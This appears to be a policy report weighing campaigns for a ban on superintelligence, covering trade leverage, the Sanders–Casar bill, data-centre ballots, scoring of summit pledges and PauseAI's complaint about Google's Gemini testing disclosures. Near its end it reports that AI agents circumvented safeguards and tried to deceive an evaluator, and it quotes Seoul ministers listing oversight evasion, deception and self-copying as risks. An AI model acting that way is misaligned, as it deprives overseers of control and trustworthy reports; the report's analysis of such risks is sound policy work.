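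The "untried" verdict is based on the 26 shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta in 2026 and at Microsoft in December 2025. It does not cover smaller companies or the seven proposals that Amazon kept off its ballot, and one of those could prove it wrong. This report gives no verdict on divestment because nobody has documented a search for examples of it.

The first of these verdicts is the easiest to change. A campaign such as PauseAI would need only a supporter who owns enough Alphabet shares and is willing to file a proposal that also states the campaign's demand for a pause. The proposal would fail, but if Alphabet let it onto the ballot, the board would have to answer it in writing.

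## Trade, chips and votes

Governments have more power over an AI developer than its shareholders do, because they decide what crosses their borders and what is legal inside them. A campaign that wins over one government may also gain a way to put pressure on another.

### What each country could withhold

A state can use trade to enforce a rule by closing its market to companies that break it or blocking their investments. It can also require export licences and grant them only if the buyer accepts conditions, such as never using exported chips to train a model above a certain size. Export licences are probably the most direct method for AI, because very few suppliers make some of the things that training needs.

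| What AI developers need | Main holders outside the US and China | Limits of withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | The Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind; Japan | Factories can go on using machines they already have, at least for a while |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC); South Korea (Samsung) | TSMC also has plants in Arizona |
| Fast memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | Micron, an American company, makes it too |
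| Large markets | The EU, India, Japan, the UK, Brazil | Developers would still have their home market |
| Data-centre sites | Gulf states with cheap energy; Nordic countries | Developers can build elsewhere |

Governments already use the chip trade this way for other purposes. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, mainly to preserve a military and technological lead. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, and the US suspended some of its own export rules in the truce that followed. A supplier can therefore get even the US to change its policy, though China is much harder to punish than the Netherlands.

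### Two plans for using trade

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would have the US and China stop first and then bring in all other countries, with economic sanctions where milder incentives failed. MIRI's *Summary* also lists restrictions on assets. The treaty would recognise a right to use, as a last resort, narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

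Under the other plan, middle powers would sign a binding agreement without waiting for Washington or Beijing, and use their combined trade to get the superpowers to join. The plan's supporters say a middle power's alternative is to ally itself with one superpower and hope the winner respects its sovereignty.

The second plan depends on four premises:

1. *The coalition controls something the target needs.* This is true, but the dependence runs both ways. ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, and US export rules can reach foreign goods made with American technology. Taiwan relies on American arms.

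2. *The target cannot find a substitute in time.* An embargo would not affect chips already in data centres, and the US and China are both building more factories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a deeper objection, that better algorithms are likely to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. MIRI argues that a partial coalition could still deter and detect violations if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. An embargo might therefore buy some years.

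3. *Members can bear the retaliation.* In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought unfair to American companies. He would presumably respond more strongly to an attempt to stop their main line of research. Members could share the losses, but Washington could also offer each of them a separate deal.

4. *Members stay united.* Their leaders want different things. At the UN in September 2026, Emmanuel Macron said that France intends to take part in the race to develop frontier models, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Lee Jae Myung of South Korea, whose companies make much of the memory, worried that countries would share AI's benefits unevenly and promised a global AI hub. Brazil's president, Lula, wanted regulation.

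MIRI's *The Coalition* answers the last objection with historical examples. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, allied with the Soviet Union, and the US and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq. But in both cases the common enemy had already seized territory. Leaders who joined an embargo over superintelligence would be acting on a forecast, and would have to believe it strongly enough to accept a recession.

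The middle powers also have no rule of their own that they could make a condition of trade. Schwab and colleagues found no prohibition that takes effect at a set level of capability in twenty such jurisdictions. A government that demanded such a prohibition from the US before adopting one itself would look hypocritical, and could have trouble defending itself under trade law, which generally requires states to treat foreign goods no worse than their own.

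Forethought, a research non-profit, suggests that middle powers gain economic leverage by building the factories, robots and semiconductor plants that powerful AI will need. It hopes this will secure them access to frontier AI and protection from whoever controls it, and does not propose using the leverage for a ban.

No government appears to have used trade to obtain a ban or a slowdown. The EU makes developers of the most powerful models manage severe risks if they want to sell there, but it does not ask them to stop. The closest legislative proposal is S. 4214, introduced in the U.S. Congress in March 2026, which would stop exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect people from AI's dangers. Congress has not passed it.

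### Recruiting parliamentarians

Campaigners have made more progress with legislators, who can question ministers, amend bills and withhold their votes. ControlAI began systematically briefing British legislators in November 2024. It asks for a meeting, explains the risk of extinction from superintelligence, and invites the legislator to sign a short statement and appear on its website. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed after more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and made up about 6% of the members of the two Houses. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

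Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, leads the British campaign, according to Fortune (2026). The supporters ControlAI lists include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

Meetings have worked much better than letters from the public. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to parliamentarians, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. Legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who refuse, so the next hundred signatures may be harder to get.

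Signatories to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The statement does not mention a ban, so a signature is not evidence of support for one. ControlAI itself has gone further by having parliamentary lawyers prepare a full draft bill, which it presented to the Prime Minister's office and invites MPs to adopt.

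The campaign has had first-stage results. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, and a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment that would recognise it as a threat to national security. But the government has not changed its position much. When more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, it maintained that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*.

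Even a British law would reach few of the developers that ControlAI worries about. ControlAI's British supporters would matter most if they persuaded their government to press Washington, but the statement they signed concerns only what Britain should do at home.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

American legislators have proposed a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced his plan on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. On 15 September he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He introduced the bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Representative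 Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

The main provisions are these, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, and the sponsors' own summary:

- **Ban.** Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. Unlike the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence, this one has no condition that would end it, so Congress would have to pass another law.
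- **Pause.** Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one.
- **Threshold.** A system would generally count as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. The department's secretary would adjust the figure every year.
- **Penalties.** People who recklessly broke certain provisions would face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others a 10-year ban from the industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".
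- **Abroad.** US policy would be to seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

PauseAI used the same figure in its 2024 proposal. Changing the figure each year would let the department respond to better algorithms, which get more out of the same amount of computation. But the ban on modification could stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw, unless the final text made an exception.

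The length of the pause would depend on politics. A president who wanted AI development to resume would have reason to staff the department quickly, perhaps with people who would write weak rules. A Senate that wanted the pause to continue could refuse to confirm the secretary.

The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed during September. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A court might well have found that some models on sale in 2026 already did this. Their later press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds people across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

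Casar said on a press call that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement and forbids using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Global Call's organisers want red lines like these, and an inspector could probably enforce them more easily than the ban on superintelligence.

Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said a ban on developing superintelligence "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also gave a supporting statement. Their support for a ban went well beyond Pacing the Frontier, whose signers asked only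 for the means to slow down.

Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill has not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September. On 2 December Sanders called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor, but only the president can formally declare one, and no vote followed. Democrats had won both chambers in November, and Sanders promised to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original backer of the House bill, wants it at the top of the party's agenda from the first day.

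A Democratic majority makes hearings on the bill likely, but not its passage. Sanders expects to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, but the bill went to Commerce, so another senator may decide whether it advances. Opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 votes. If the bill passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats may also be divided over prison terms of 20 years.

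TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that without enforceable international agreements, foreign companies could continue work that was illegal in the US. The sponsors answer with the clause on export controls, which might slow competitors but would have to work against China without such an agreement.

### The data-centre ballots

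In his December speech Sanders cited local votes on data centres as evidence that Americans want Congress to act. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40, according to the completed count in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people. Newsweek's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) gives the same total.

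Some articles still say that about 45 measures were on the ballot and 33 passed, but The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives "at least 33" as a tally of votes tracked soon after the election. Sanders's figure of 46 communities out of 47 matches the election reference site Ballotpedia's count of all the measures decided in 2026, as Chen (2026) explains in *Election results 2026*.

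Most measures restricted data centres without banning them outright. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Of the Ohio towns that Trapnell lists, four banned centres using more than 25 megawatts and five banned all data centres. Other places approved pauses, some lasting 180 days. One measure in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

Voters mostly worried about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, told Mother Jones (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. According to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, found the same concern about bills and the power grid in cities, suburbs and farming areas.

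A developer could satisfy many of these voters by paying for its own power plant and using less water, which would stop their bills rising without slowing its research. National Law Review gives developers similar advice. A town that refuses a data centre may only send it to another town, and state laws often protect projects that already have approval. Companies that have already built may gain, because new competitors will find sites harder to get.

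Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, therefore treats these votes as decisions about permits and costs. This seems right, though the same voters may also fear superintelligence, which was not on the ballot. In a Politico poll reported by Giella (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

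The votes could still help the prohibition campaigns. Enough local limits would make computing power scarcer and more expensive, which would slow AI training even if voters didn't intend that. The votes also give politicians a reason to oppose the industry publicly. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". S. 4214 is an attempt to combine the two causes, since it would halt construction of AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed an AI safety law. But an alliance based on concern about electricity prices could end if the companies agree to pay for the electricity.

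### Trump's refusal

President Trump is the main obstacle to all of these routes. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that his government would have no part in what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. He compared warnings that AI will kill everyone to warnings about global warming, which he also dismisses. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* quotes him as saying, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures, but neither the US nor China had joined them.

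Trump also said that official US documents would replace the phrase "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". This makes the campaigners' main demand harder to explain, because if officials use the term for every chatbot, a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on all AI.

Campaigners hope that governments can come to see a halt as in their own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine when this could happen. A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, compares the effects of trade pressure and fear of catastrophe. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and a rival's victory at −50, and gives itself a 60% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, compared with zero if everyone verifiably stops. A trade penalty of 20 would halve that, and the government would still race. If it instead believed that racing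 carried a 20% chance of a catastrophe valued at −500, racing would be worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 500 = −68, and it would want a general halt even without a trade penalty.

On these numbers, changing what a government believes about the danger has more effect than penalizing it for ignoring the danger. Trade pressure could sway a government that was already worried, but Trump publicly treats the danger as a story invented by his opponents. An embargo by middle powers might even strengthen his case, since he could present it as the globalist scheme he had warned about.

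### Verdict

| Form of leverage | Who has applied it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Trade or supplies withheld to obtain a ban or slowdown | Nobody | Untried |
| Legislators recruited to press their own government | ControlAI | Used |
| A bill to prohibit superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | Used |
| Local ballots on data centres | Residents and local campaigns | Used by others |

The "untried" judgement is based on English-language news reports and policy papers up to 2 December 2026, which contain proposals for such pressure but no case of it. A government could have made the demand privately in trade talks, and that might not become public for years.

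Sanders and Casar count as a prohibition campaign because they are organising support for a ban, and their bill is a formal request to Congress to impose it on AI companies. The earlier verdict on staff statements changes to "used" because current employees endorsed the bill, and so backed a ban before a particular legislature. The verdict on ballots would change if a prohibition campaign sponsored a local measure whose stated reason was the danger of advanced AI.

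## Holding governments to their declarations

Most of the governments that campaigners lobby have already signed at least one statement about the dangers of AI. Quoting these statements back to them takes far fewer resources than an embargo, but it works only if the governments made promises specific enough to break.

### What governments have promised

Groups of governments or their leaders have issued six main international texts on advanced AI since 2023. An outsider can prove that a government has breached one only if the text names something the government will do and sets a date, or at least an event, as the deadline.

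| Text | Who endorsed it | Operative words | Could anyone prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries, without China, and the EU | "plan to collaborate" on thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" | Partly |
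| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN members | "commit to" establish a scientific panel and initiate a global dialogue | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, without the US and UK | "highlighted the importance of reinforcing the diversity of the AI ecosystem" | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the US and China | "take note" of schemes that are "voluntary and non-binding" | No |
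| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 22 leaders from 20 countries | "explore creating an international institution" | Hardly |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participants resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. A government that does nothing can say that no action was appropriate. The last sentence is the easiest to check, because in it the countries looked forward to meeting again in 2024, which they did in Seoul.

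The most useful text for a prohibition campaign is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". They set a loose deadline, aiming to develop proposals before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

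The ministers said AI could pose severe risks if it could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of AI that could evade human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission.

Officials and reporters made the promise sound stronger in retelling it. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", though ministers had stated only a plan and an ambition. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described 27 nations and the EU as setting "red lines". But ministers never agreed that anybody would have to stop on reaching a threshold, so a government could have kept the promise in full without prohibiting anything.

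Campaigners could fairly hold Britain to a firmer commitment. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said in the same press release that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". But Rishi Sunak called a general election that same day and lost it in July, and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden three weeks before the Paris summit. By the time the proposals were due, Britain and the United States, two of the most important signatories, had new governments that could treat the plan as their predecessors' commitment. China attended the ministerial meeting without joining the agreement, as MLex (2024) reported.

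Governments committed to less in later summit texts. The US and UK refused to sign the Paris statement, according to Business Standard (2025), and its signatories set no thresholds. In New Delhi, participants in the AI Impact Summit (2026) took note of a charter, a playbook and several voluntary platforms. The US and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, which had the support of 91 countries and organisations by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the text contained no concrete commitments.

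UN members made the clearest promises in the *Global Digital Compact*, a 2024 agreement on digital technology that excludes military uses. They committed to create the scientific panel that Bengio and Ressa now chair and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and they kept both promises. The General Assembly adopted terms for the two bodies on 26 August 2025, as CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) reports, and the dialogue formally opened a month later.

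Governments have made precise commitments to set up institutions but vague ones to limit AI. If the General Assembly had created neither of the bodies promised in the Compact, anyone could have pointed to the gap, but those bodies study and discuss AI rather than limit it. UN members also undertook in the Compact to promote "robust human oversight" of AI systems, and a government would have to do something quite extreme before anyone could show that it had failed to promote oversight.

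### The Call for Control

The newest text is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched at the UN on 21 September. By then 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The US, China, Britain and France had not joined (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

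The leaders mostly told other people what to do. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), they asked three groups to act:

- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation".
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
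- **UN members** should explore an institution able to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Støre compared the proposed international body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency can send inspectors to nuclear sites, but the leaders asked UN members only to explore the idea of such a body, so a single meeting about it would meet their request.

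Campaigners can still use the call. Testing becomes mandatory only when a government requires it, so they could ask any of the 20 governments when it will introduce the law. Nine of the 20 countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates) had also signed the Seoul statement, as had the EU. In 2024 they hoped to propose thresholds within nine months. In 2026 their leaders wanted an institution that would act when a model crossed a threshold, but they did not name any thresholds. A campaigner in Berlin or Ottawa could reasonably ask what happened to the proposals.

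### How shadow reporting works

Campaigners who want to show that a government has fallen short usually write a shadow report, a civil-society account to set beside the government's own. UN human rights committees have the most settled procedure for using them:

1. **The government reports.** A country that joins the UN convention on discrimination against women, for instance, must report within a year and then at least every four years.
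2. **Local groups write their own account.** They usually follow the order of the treaty's articles, so that a committee member can compare the two, and they add the cases and figures that officials left out.
3. **The committee asks questions.** Its independent experts send the government a list of issues, often with help from the groups' reports.
4. **Officials answer in public.** A delegation comes before the committee, and the groups usually brief the experts beforehand.
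5. **The committee publishes its conclusions.** It cannot enforce its recommendations, but campaigners can quote them at home and return to them in the next round.

The Landmine Monitor shows how a campaign can do much of this itself. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines set it up in 1998 because the Mine Ban Treaty had no standing inspectorate. Researchers in many countries compare what governments declare about their mines with what they find out independently. They publish the results every year and cover countries that have not joined the treaty.

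Monitors of the Mine Ban Treaty had an advantage that AI campaigners lack, because the treaty gives each member four years to destroy its stockpiled mines. When Belarus, Greece and Turkey missed their deadline of 1 March 2008, they could argue only about the reasons. But a government can escape a clear promise by openly withdrawing from it. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all endorsed the Call for Control, left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared Russia.

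None of the summit declarations on AI requires governments to report on what they have done, and no committee exists to question them. Campaigners therefore have no official account to respond to and must first reconstruct a government's record themselves.

### A perfect score for the G20

The G20 Research Group, a largely student team at the University of Toronto, assesses whether governments keep promises of this kind. It takes a commitment from a summit, defines its words, and scores each member on what it did afterwards. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) presents the group's results for nine commitments, one of which concerned AI, from the G20 leaders' meeting of September 2023. India held a separate AI summit in the same city in 2026.

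The G20 leaders had promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The researchers split this into two parts, cooperation and discussions on governance, and collected what each member did between 11 September 2023 and 10 October 2024. They then gave each member one of three scores:

- **+1** if it had promoted cooperation and also furthered discussions on governance;
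- **0** if it had promoted cooperation only;
- **−1** if it had done neither.

The group also converts the average to a percentage, in which −1 is 0%, 0 is 50% and +1 is 100%.

All 20 members, including Russia and China, scored +1, so the G20 achieved 100%. For example, the researchers credited Argentina with helping to organise a seminar on web accessibility and AI, holding a regional conference on AI and digital sovereignty, and joining a group of countries that support the G7's principles on AI. They also counted a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which passed by consensus, so every country in the G20 could claim some credit for it.

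The definitions made failure almost impossible. A member could "promote" cooperation by supporting an existing effort, and a "verbal reference affirmation", which seems to mean speaking in favour of it, counted as action. This was a fair reading of the commitment, since the leaders had promised only to talk. But campaigners cannot use a score that everybody passes to criticise anyone, and a minister could quote it as proof that the G20 takes AI seriously.

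### Scoring the Seoul promise

The Seoul plan for thresholds is a better subject because it had an intended product and a date. The signatories planned to collaborate, so the simplest way to score the plan is to treat them as one group. The scoring period runs from 22 May 2024 to 9 February 2025, the day before the Paris summit opened.

| Indicator | Evidence that would count | What the record shows |
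|---|---|---|
| Governments consulted companies, civil society and academics about thresholds | Consultation papers, records of workshops | Yes. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, held a public consultation on risk thresholds in mid-2024 |
| Governments defined dangerous capabilities more exactly than they had in Seoul | A joint technical paper | In part. Safety institutes from nine countries and the EU agreed on general principles for assessing risk in November 2024 |
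| Governments proposed at least one threshold before Paris | A dated document that names a level of capability or risk | None in the Paris statement |

A sensible rule would give +1 for a proposal made in time, 0 for joint work on thresholds without a proposal, and −1 for neither, so the signatories score 0, or 50%. The score is provisional, because one of them may have shared a proposal privately with the others or published one that attracted little attention. A full report would require checking the official papers of all 27 countries and the EU.

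Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. EU governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day before the Seoul statement, so this threshold cannot be a result of the statement's promise and should not raise the score.

The scoring rule affects the result more than the evidence does. The signatories would probably score +1 if verbal support counted, as it did for the G20, but would score −1 if only a published threshold counted. The same record can therefore produce a compliance score of 100%, 50% or 0%. A campaign that wants officials to believe its score should publish the rule before it collects the evidence, and send each government a draft to correct.

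Even if they received a low score, ministers could reasonably reply that they had announced an ambition, and that failing to achieve it did not necessarily mean breaking their word. A careful campaigner would therefore not accuse them of a breach. The campaigner could accurately write that governments hoped to propose thresholds before February 2025 and that the statement from the Paris summit contained none, which a minister would still find awkward to explain.

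The incidents of 2026 make the explanation harder. By July, OpenAI's agents had circumvented safeguards and tried to deceive an evaluator, two of the dangers that ministers had listed in Seoul. A campaign can ask a government which threshold, if any, the agents had crossed. Answering requires only what the government had planned to work out, not a forecast about superintelligence.

Scoring penalizes only governments that promised something. China avoids a low score on Seoul because it didn't sign, and the US and UK avoid one on the Paris statement for the same reason. If campaigners embarrass only signatories, cautious governments will sign vaguer texts or none. The Landmine Monitor partly addresses this problem by covering non-members too. An AI report could likewise list the countries that refused to sign beside those that signed and did little.

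### Which reports on AI exist

The G20 Research Group's chapter is a clear example of outsiders scoring governments on a summit promise about AI, though it was not written as part of a campaign and the promise was not about severe risk.

Under the G7's reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025, companies answer a questionnaire about how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD publishes their answers. A shadow report would challenge official accounts like these. The answers would help campaigners check companies, but the framework does not require governments to report what they have done themselves.

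The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit in Washington, comes closer. It grades dozens of countries on their AI policies, based partly on whether they have endorsed the OECD's AI principles and put them into practice. The centre also argues for prohibiting the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance. But the OECD principles are general standards such as fairness and transparency, and a country could follow them all while its companies raced to build superintelligence.

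Campaigners may soon have a better occasion for a shadow report. UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to hold a high-level review during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Secretary-General will write a progress report for it, and the members promised "meaningful participation of all stakeholders", including civil society. Governments are due to settle the format during the current session. The review is probably the closest thing to a treaty committee that the AI campaigns will get, but it covers everything from internet access to data protection, and AI could easily get only an hour.

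### A deadline that governments never accepted

Governments did not accept the Global Call's deadline of the end of 2026, so they will break no promise by missing it.

Governments are almost certain to miss the deadline. On 24 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was still asking countries to develop a "globally inclusive framework" for managing AI risks, and he gave them another year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). When the Global Call appeared, Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* said the US and China were unlikely to slow down to enact red lines, and Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted "an uphill battle turning words into action".

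A campaign that announced on 1 January 2027 that governments had broken their own deadline would be wrong, and officials would point this out. It could accurately say that governments had ignored a request from more than 300 prominent people. That would give it moral leverage at best, because the signatories set the deadline, not the governments.

Campaigners for the Global Call can make a stronger argument by citing the texts that governments signed instead of the Call's own deadline. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that the Call wanted red lines to build on "existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments". The Seoul agreement is the obvious text to start with. But an agreement to identify thresholds falls well short of an agreement to forbid anything, and a campaigner who blurred the two would repeat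 the mistake in the headlines of May 2024.

Guterres's date has the same weakness. He can urge governments to act but cannot commit them, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to hold them to the date. A year is not an unreasonable amount of time, since UN members took eleven months to turn the Compact's promise of a panel and a dialogue into agreed terms. But neither body can restrict anyone, and governments that accept a panel of scientists may well refuse inspections.

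The General Assembly could make his request checkable by passing a resolution that names a product and a date. Campaigners could then score governments on whether they kept that promise. This might be a more useful goal for 2027 than another open letter with its own deadline, even if the first resolution promised only negotiations.

### Verdict

Some campaigners quote a government's own promise back to it, as ControlAI does when its campaign statement cites Britain's promise of binding AI regulation. The Labour Party made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, weeks before it took office. ControlAI probably chose it because it is a domestic pledge and firmer than anything ministers signed at a summit.

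Scoring governments on their summit promises about AI is rated "used by others", based on the G20 Research Group's report. This rating would change if a prohibition campaign published scores for governments on the Seoul promise and asked a particular government for a ban or a red line. Nobody has documented a search of the campaigns' own publications for that form of the tactic, so calling it "untried" would be too strong.

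## Holding AI companies to their pledges and charters

AI companies have said more than governments have about when they would stop. A company that breaks its word may face a court case, a fine or only bad press, depending on the kind of promise.

| Kind of promise | Example | Who can enforce it | The company's easiest way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding purpose | OpenAI's duty as a charity to benefit the public | Courts and state attorneys general | Restructure, if the attorneys general don't object |
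| Pledge to governments | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Nobody; a breach costs only reputation | Read vague words generously |
| The company's own safety framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Nobody outside the company | Rewrite it |
| Framework that the law requires it to follow | Frameworks under California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Promise less in the version the law covers |

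### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit on 21 May 2024, the day before ministers there announced their own plan for thresholds. The companies included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. The strongest promise is in paragraph IV of the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A company that cannot keep a risk below its threshold commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a conditional ban, much like the ones campaigners want, except that each company chooses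 its own threshold and decides whether its model has crossed it.

The companies also promised in paragraph VIII to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments," take part in assessing their models.

### PauseAI's case against Google

PauseAI accused Google of breaking paragraph VIII when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguably the most capable model available at the time. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* gives the sequence of events in 2025:

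- **25 March.** Google let anyone use the model free of charge, under the label "experimental", and published nothing about safety tests.
- **3 April.** Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card, the document that describes a model and its testing, because the release was experimental.
- **9 April.** Google told Fortune that it had tested the model internally. It did not answer direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested it too.
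- **16 April.** Google published a model card that did not mention outside testing.
- **28 April.** Google added a mention of "third party external testers" but did not name them.
- **By June.** Google had published longer reports, still without naming the testers or saying whether any government was involved.

In June PauseAI's supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. On 29 August the group's British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, signed by 60 parliamentarians. The list in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) has since grown to 63, made up of 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords (two of them bishops) and 27 members of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their own MPs to ask for signatures.

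PauseAI's demands in the letter were modest and did not include a pause. It asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say for each release which agencies and outside testers were involved and when.

The accusation of breaking paragraph VIII is fairly strong, because reporters had asked Google directly about the institute and got no answer. But the paragraph sets no deadline and does not specify who should receive the explanation. Google could have argued that it still had time to explain, or that telling the British government was enough.

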